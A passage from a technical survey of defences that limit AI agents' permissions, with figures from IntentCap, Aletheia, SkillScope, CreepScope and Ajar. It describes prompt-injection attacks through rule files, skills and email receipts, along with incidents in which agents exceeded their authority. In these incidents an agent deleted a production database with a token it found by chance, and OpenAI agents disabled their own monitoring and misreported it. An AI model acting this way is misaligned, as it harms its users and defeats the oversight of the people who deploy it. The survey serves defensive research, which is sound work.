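Nobody has yet tested the defence on a running agent under attack. Replaying recorded events is not equivalent, because a recorded attacker can't react to the defence. Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the system and targets its labelling or leases, to future work. They also haven't yet measured how many attacks succeed from start to finish or how much delay the checks add. A labelling mistake would be serious, since the checker uses the labels to decide who owns what.

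The PDF task also suits the design, because the user selects the files and names the repository. A request such as "Fix the build" names neither the file to edit nor the package to read. An intent issuer that accepts only explicit selections would extract very little from it, and the agent would have to ask the user questions. Zheng and colleagues let the user authorise a way of selecting something instead of naming it, but their published results don't show how well this works with vague requests.

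### Testing whether a permission is needed

IntentCap checks who supplied each part of a request. *Aletheia* instead tests whether the requested permission is needed. It does this for the rule files that coding agents load at the start of a job, such as AGENTS.md. These files matter for deceptive plans because the agent reads them before it writes its plan, and all three successful attacks on CapScope came through such a file.

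In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. A rule file in the project contains an instruction to upload an archive to another machine before finishing. The agent could do both, and the renamed function would pass every test, so checking the finished code wouldn't reveal the upload.

A language model first translates the rule into the permissions it calls for. Here there are three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the other machine. Aletheia then makes the comparison described earlier, removing each of the three in turn and restoring the project before every run. If $C$ is the full configuration, $C^{-p}$ the one without permission $p$, and $Y$ and $Y^{-p}$ the code the two runs produce, then

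$$\text{Unnecessary}(p) \iff \text{Pass}(Y) \wedge \text{Pass}(Y^{-p}) \wedge A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C)$$

The last condition is there because permissions overlap. If the rule also includes a request to read the whole project folder, the agent can still read the archive after the separate permission for it is removed. A successful run would then not show whether the agent needed to read the archive.

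Someone other than the rule's author has to supply the tests. Otherwise the author could define the upload as part of a successful job, and Aletheia would accept the demand it was meant to examine. For the same reason, the permissions that every run receives are set independently of the rule.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in its evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. All of these tests used the same renaming task and the same model. Renaming a function requires little more than editing the code and running tests, so almost any extra access would be unnecessary. A harder test would use a task that requires an upload, such as publishing a new version, and a rule that adds a second upload destination.

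A flag also doesn't prove malice. A rule may call for a permission that the current task doesn't need but the next one does, and the paper makes this point about its three false alarms. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary either, because the agent may have chosen a bad approach or run out of time.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

*SkillScope* applies a similar test to skills, which people download from public marketplaces. One real skill, deep-work, is described as keeping a local record of the user's periods of concentrated work and charting them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history for transmission, while the user sees only the chart they asked for.

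SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and uses a language model to pick out those that don't seem to fit the declared purpose. Whether many of these actions are acceptable depends on the task, since sending a report is fine if the user asked for that. SkillScope therefore writes user requests that would lead to each suspicious action and runs each request twice, once normally and once with the action removed. The model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the job still succeeded without it, which are the two parts of SkillScope's definition of over-privilege.

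On 200 skills that people had labelled, 100 of them over-privileged, SkillScope found 95 of the over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. A model that judged the actions without running anything found 82 and wrongly flagged 25, which suggests that declarations are hard to check by reading alone.

SkillScope then examined 68,312 skills and found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 (nearly 10%). Manual checks of a sample suggest that about 94% of these findings are correct. The 6,590 skills include the work of careless developers as well as dishonest ones, and the method doesn't try to separate them. This may not matter much for controlling permissions, because the skills have excess access in both cases.

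SkillScope's verdicts depend on language models that sometimes misjudge, and it covers only behaviour that appears in the skill's files or during the test runs. To repair a skill, SkillScope rewrites it so that the agent performs a suspicious action only if the user's task calls for it. This cut over-privileged actions in the tests from 472 to 54, but some of the 54 remained because the agent overlooked the new restriction among the surrounding instructions. An enforcer outside the agent would not have depended on the agent noticing the restriction.

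Both methods examine text that someone wrote in advance for use in many tasks. Aletheia takes about 44 seconds and costs $0.22 per harmless rule file, which is reasonable for a file that a project keeps for months. An agent's plan serves only one task. To find out whether the plan was padded, the system would have to run the task several times in a safe copy of the environment before allowing the agent to do it once. This could be worthwhile for a job that runs every night, but hardly for a summary of today's issues.

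### Who writes the reason

When a system can't decide about a request for more access, it usually asks a person, who wants to know why the agent needs it. If the agent has been hijacked, the attacker controls the reason it gives. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose building the explanation from facts that the credential issuer already holds: the task, the permissions requested and what the session has been exposed to.

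In the simulated attack, the hijacked agent might justify its request for 22 more private repositories by saying it needs background for an accurate summary, which sounds sensible. The issuer's records would instead show the owner that the task is an issue summary, that the session has read text from the public, and that the agent already holds eight private repositories. With those records, the owner can see the problem without knowing about the injection.

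Claude Code's auto mode hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for the same reason. In Anthropic's tests, showing the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at spotting actions that went too far. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the agent's messages, because Anthropic added them together with the tool results, and it suspects that the longer transcript was part of the problem. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but without the user's messages it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

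Leaving out the agent's account loses information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this loss to keep injected text out. An issuer with its own record of tool calls could perhaps supply the missing fact without the approver relying on the agent's account.

An agent can also read too much into the user's words. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission for more than anyone had authorised, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), and one of the agents later gave its user a false account of what it had done. So tracing a grant back to the request isn't enough if the agent decides what the request meant.

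### Rewarding agents for broad grants

The existing tests mostly plant an injection and count how often it works. None of them shows what happens when agents have a reason to ask for too much, and that is the case on which the dispute turns. A direct test would give them one. Researchers could train agents on simulated tasks with the reward

$$r = v + \lambda \, |A(F) \setminus T|$$

where $v$ is 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and the second term pays it for every surplus operation it obtains. With $\lambda$ at zero, the agent has no reason to pad. As $\lambda$ rises, so does the temptation.

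Each group of agents would work under a different rule. The first would get its grant from its plan and the second from the request. In the third, the plan could only narrow what the request allows. If the plan counts as evidence, the surplus in the first group should grow with $\lambda$ as the agents learn what to write. In the third group, the surplus should never exceed what the request alone would have granted. If it did, something in the system would be treating the agent's plan as authority. The attackers should also know how the defence works, so that the test includes the adaptive attacks that IntentCap hasn't been tested against.

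The runs with $\lambda$ at zero matter just as much, because they measure what honest agents lose when their plans can only narrow the grant. Suppose these agents finish 78% of the tasks, and agents that get permissions from their own plans finish 80%. Hardly anyone would accept the risk of padded plans for two percentage points. If the agents limited to narrowing finished only 50%, people would be under considerable pressure to believe the agent's plan, and much would depend on how well they judge its requests for more permissions.

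Parkinson and colleagues suggest showing owners injected requests, either one at a time or in a batch with an explanation, and measuring how many malicious ones they approve and how long they take. The same study could vary who writes the explanation, so that some owners see the agent's reason and others see only the issuer's facts. To test the issuer, Parkinson and colleagues propose software that tries every possible sequence of requests up to a certain length and either confirms that the limits hold or produces the shortest sequence that breaks them.

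Researchers would need to separately score cases where an agent misuses permissions it was correctly granted. If an agent with permission to repair the game's code puts a back door in it, all the rules will do equally badly, so counting these cases with the rest would make the rules look more alike than they are.

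## How overly broad derived policies fail

Even when an agent declares its plan honestly and the policy generator is careful, the agent can receive much more access than the task needs. The service may offer only broad permissions, or software may drop a restriction while turning the policy into a credential.

An overly broad derived policy may still be better than none, since an attacker who takes over the agent can do less than they could with the user's whole account. The opposing argument is that a derived policy looks like a considered decision, so people who know that software derived and checked the permissions may stop looking for excess that they would have noticed in an obviously broad token.

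### Permissions too coarse for the limit

Suppose an agent has to report on a company's public price list, and the database has only one read permission, which covers every table, including the one with salaries. Even if the policy generator correctly works out that the agent needs only the prices, it has to grant access to the salaries too or leave the agent unable to work.

Real services have similar gaps. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, used database vendors' documentation to set up least-privilege roles. In Cassandra, permission to modify data includes permission to empty a whole table, so an agent allowed to correct one order can also erase all of them.

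OAuth scopes are also too coarse to restrict individual payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can permit transfers but can't limit them to "$100 to Bob". A spending cap doesn't solve this, because an agent asked to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 cap. A proposed OAuth extension lets a scope include particular values, but each call then needs its own scope, so the user must again confirm every step.

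In April 2026, an overly broad token let a coding agent at a company called PocketOS delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. The agent had hit a credential problem during a routine task and found the token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains. Its founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, said nobody there knew that it also gave access to every operation of the hosting service, Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make clear which to choose.

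Those narrower tokens restrict an agent to one workspace or one project, but they don't seem to limit what it can do there. According to a pinned answer in a Railway forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, the service has no read-only tokens. A policy generator choosing among the same tokens might therefore have picked the narrowest one and still let the agent delete that project's data. Railway recovered the database, and deletions through its API now take effect only after 48 hours.

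### Restrictions lost on the way to the credential

Sometimes the policy sets the right limit but the credential allows more. In the earlier example, the user approves one summary for Alice, but the credential permits any email.

Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this breaks. Let $[\![P]\!]$ be everything the approved policy $P$ permits, and let $E(K)$ be every effect possible under $K$, the credentials and checks that put the policy into practice. Services and policies describe operations differently, so a mapping $\alpha$ translates the effects into the policy's terms. The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions only if

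$$\alpha(E(K)) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

In the example, the only action in $[\![P]\!]$ is sending summary $S$ to Alice. With a general mail credential, $E(K)$ includes sending any text to any address. Sending $S$ to Bob is therefore in $E(K)$ but not in $[\![P]\!]$, so the condition fails.

Adding a check on the recipient would exclude Bob, but the agent could still send Alice the salary table. A gateway that checks both recipient and content would satisfy the condition, as long as the agent has no other route to the mail service. If the user allowed only one email, the sets must contain sequences of actions, because sending $S$ to Alice twice would also break the policy.

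Software can check the condition for simple policies if the mapping includes every effect. For example, if Alice's address forwards to a shared mailbox, the mapping has to count everyone who reads that mailbox as a recipient. An implementation that blocks all email also meets the condition, although it is useless.

An overly broad policy can also pass this test. If $P$ permits any email to anyone, the general mail credential implements it perfectly.

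### Every check passes

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) tested what happens when a derived policy is too broad. In its system, trusted software approves a request and issues a signed, single-use grant for one exact action, including its target and parameters. The agent never holds the real credential. It presents the grant to a gateway, which checks the request against the grant before acting.

He and Yu tested the gateway in October. It refused the request when the agent changed the target after approval, and when 32 calls tried to use the same grant at once, only one took effect. They then installed a deliberately permissive policy and had the agent request an undesirable drain, which takes a machine out of service. The policy allowed the drain, the software signed a valid grant, the gateway verified the request, and the target applied the change.

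This result was almost certain in advance. The requests came from a script, the target was a mock-up, and no language model took part, so the test can't measure how often derived policies are this loose. It does show that an investigator would find the same record after the harmful drain as after a proper one, with a valid signature, a matching target and a single use of the grant. He and Yu's proofs guarantee that each action matches its grant, but they explicitly don't cover whether the policy behind the grant was sensible.

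### Harmless separately, dangerous together

A generator can grant permissions that are each justified but together form the kind of dangerous combination that the Rule of Two forbids. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and another that makes web requests, which together can leak a document.

The earlier definition of an over-grant doesn't cover this case, because it applies to each operation separately. If the task needs both tools, neither is surplus. The paper's remedy is to intersect the policies of all the tools an agent passes through and reject any path that exceeds the intersection. A restriction on the file reader would then still apply when the agent reaches the web tool.

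In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data out, and found that 651 of the skills contained none of them individually. They then checked all 211,575 pairs of those 651 skills and found that 22.25% contained a forbidden combination.

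That figure greatly overestimates the real danger because the scanner matched patterns in text. After people audited 200 matches, the researchers estimated that about 18% were real risks, or very roughly 4% of all pairs. The risk also depends on the model. When a request called for downloading and running a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least downloaded it in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that kept the request the same, compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the combination of skills didn't make the agent more willing to comply here, although it determines what an agent can do.

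Some combinations involve no forbidden operation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes an assistant that can read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and could infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Banning the combination would defeat the assistant's purpose. The paper lists possible remedies, including limits on queries and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but treats none as settled. Noyan found that rules banning even simple pairs blocked up to 31% of a department's legitimate tasks.

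### CreepScope: permissions that outlast their use

A grant can contain exactly the permissions a task needs and still be too broad at any one step. Suppose an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message. If it holds all three permissions throughout, at every step it has two that it isn't using.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, published in October, count this surplus step by step. Let $A_t$ be the permissions available at step $t$ and $N_t$ those the step needs. The exposure of a task with $n$ steps is

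$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} |A_t \setminus N_t|$$

In the three-step example, if the agent holds every permission throughout, the total is $2+2+2=6$. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is $0+1+2=3$. If each permission expires after its step, the total is 0.

The researchers wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. They replayed each one under four ways of granting permissions, with and without an attack, making 96 runs. The averages without an attack were:

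| What the agent holds | Exposure | Part of it after last use | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission in that field of work | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission from its first use onwards | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows what a perfect generator would produce from a perfect plan. It removes most of the exposure, but half of what remains comes from permissions the agent has finished using. Granting each permission only when the agent needs it removes the other half. Only expiry reduces the exposure that remains after a permission's last use, which is the same in the first three rows.

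The zeros in the last row follow from the design, because Yu and colleagues supplied the correct permission for every step, which a real system would have to infer. They also wrote the workflows themselves, with no branches or retries, so the other figures don't estimate how much exposure deployed agents have.

A second test used a small model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mailbox. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the approved email, a delivery receipt arrived with a hidden instruction to send another email to an outsider. The model tried to obey in all 12 runs with the attack. The outsider's email went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The model completed the required work in all 24 runs, including 12 without the attack.

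The repeats gave identical results, so they count as only one case. The attack's timing also favoured the defence. The simulator authorises operations by name only, so an injection that changed the recipient of the first email would probably have succeeded under the one-step lease too.

### Ajar: measuring what a defence would allow

Tests that count successful attacks miss access that a defence would have allowed but the agent never used. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) measures that access with a tool of the same name, which sends the defence calls that the agent never made and records which ones the defence would allow.

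In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which means changing scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An injection in the same file is meant to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to an attacker. Ajar submits both changes to the defence, along with actions the task doesn't need, such as checking the account balance or setting the rent to 0.01. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policy, Progent allowed the correct rent but also 0, 0.01 and 12,000 entered as text. CaMeL refused all four amounts, including the correct one.

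A surplus call that reads a calendar matters less than one that moves money, so the researchers weight each call $c$ by its possible harm, $w(c)$. A reversible action that affects only the user counts 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or another person counts 27, with 3 and 9 for cases in between. If $X$ is the set of surplus calls and $X_{\text{allowed}}$ those the defence allows, its leakage is

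$$\frac{\sum_{c \in X_{\text{allowed}}} w(c)}{\sum_{c \in X} w(c)}$$

Suppose a test offers ten surplus calendar reads, each with a weight of 1, and one surplus payment with a weight of 27. A defence that allows only the reads leaks 10/37 of the total weight, or 27%, while one that allows only the payment leaks 73%.

Sharma and colleagues ran five defences on 10,471 tests they generated from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The defences were Progent, CaMeL, Claude Code's auto mode, AC4A (in which a model writes one policy per task) and Permission Assistant (a model that judges each call against the user's request). The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, along with three reference points the researchers constructed.

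| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Attacks it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100% | 100% | 609 of 609 |
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 |
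| List of exact tools and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 |

Even a plain list of tools removes nearly two thirds of the weighted surplus. The four systems below auto mode remove about nine tenths, but their results are too close to rank reliably. Auto mode's figure is high partly because it mainly blocks destructive or irreversible actions and lets harmless surplus through. Without the harm weights, its leakage is 54%.

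A policy can be tight without blocking much work. Progent and AC4A leak almost the same amount, but agents completed 87.6% of their tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. Much of Progent's tightness comes from revising its policy as the agent works. Freezing Progent's first policy raised leakage from 10.3% to 16.1% but barely changed the share of required calls it allowed.

The results depend on the labels that mark calls as surplus. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of these labels, and the rest come from the researchers' rules. Ajar would also count a call as surplus if it was part of a valid solution that used a tool outside AgentDojo's reference solution.

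Sharma and colleagues couldn't show that lower leakage prevents attacks. The AgentDojo attack they tried failed even against an agent with no defence, because the model ignored it. The last column therefore shows how many attacks each policy would permit if an agent attempted them.

### When a narrower grant changes nothing

Kaya and colleagues measured the actual damage done by agents running on four small open models. The agents were given database tasks with hidden hazards, such as an ambiguous request to clean up test data. Each agent had either the default access of a new installation or a least-privilege role. The least-privilege roles limited agents to ordinary data work and weren't derived from individual tasks, so they are a fair example of a grant narrower than full access but still too broad.

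Across eight systems, the roles reduced the permanent loss of protected data on six. Much of that data was a backup copy, however. The share of trials in which an agent permanently destroyed original records shows a different pattern:

| System | Default access | Least-privilege role |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
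| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenSearch | 3.2% | 3.0% |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the role withheld those commands. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the role stopped agents from emptying or removing tables but let them delete rows, so they could still obey a note planted in the data that asked them to delete cancelled orders. In the task about freeing disk space, agents responded to a refusal by deleting rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

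Kaya and colleagues chose this measure after seeing the first results, and each system has only about a dozen independent tasks, so the individual percentages are uncertain. The explanation is still convincing, because removing many permissions achieves little if the one that allows the damage remains.

Snapshots are another possible remedy. Cassandra, whose permission to modify data is coarse, takes one before anyone empties or removes a table. Agents destroyed protected data in 83 trials across the two kinds of access, and the researchers could restore it in all but one. They ran the recovery within seconds of the loss, which a company that notices a week later can't do.

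### Does the gain outweigh the false confidence?

A policy that only removes permissions can't by itself make an agent more dangerous. It can do so only by changing what people do, for instance if they review less carefully. Let $b$ be the share of possible harm that the policy leaves open, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the shares of harmful actions that reviewers miss without the policy and with it. The policy is a net gain if

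$$b \, m_1 < m_0$$

For the plain list of tools, Ajar's leakage suggests a $b$ of about 0.36, so reviewers would have to miss almost three times as many harmful actions to cancel the gain. The testers in Anthropic's study already missed about 86% of dangerous commands. Their miss rate couldn't rise that much, so even a loose policy helps reviewers like them. But for a careful reviewer who misses only 20%, the gain disappears if that share rises above about 56%.

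On PostgreSQL, $b$ was close to 1 for original records, so any loss of attention there would make the role worse than no role. This argument assumes that leakage is proportional to harm, which nobody has shown, but it explains why both sides can be right about different systems.

None of these studies measured $m_1$, so the evidence for false confidence is indirect. PocketOS's founder said the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Even when people read a policy, it can be hard to see how broad it is. In one cloud application that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined, a policy of three statements expanded to 3,110 permissions across ten functions. These cases show that people overlook excess access, but not that a derived or validated policy makes them overlook more of it.

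### Measuring both the grant and the reviewer

Testers should report what a grant permits, weighted by harm as in Ajar, and how long each permission stays available, as in CreepScope. They should also record what agents do when an attack or an error gives them a reason to use permissions the task doesn't need. Otherwise, they might credit the PostgreSQL role with every command it blocked.

Two experiments would do much to settle the dispute. One would take attacks that current models don't ignore, run them against policies with different amounts of leakage, and check whether damage falls as leakage does. Yu and colleagues say that researchers still have to test this for permissions that outlast their use.

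The other experiment would test the reviewers. Researchers could show three groups the same over-broad grants. The first group would see them as ordinary tokens, the second as policies that software has derived and validated, and the third as validated policies with a plain list of what each allows beyond the task, such as "can email anyone". The researchers would count how often each group notices the excess permissions and how many harmful actions it catches once the agent starts work. If the second group does much worse than the first, and the third does not, a system that derives permissions should have to list the excess permissions with each grant.
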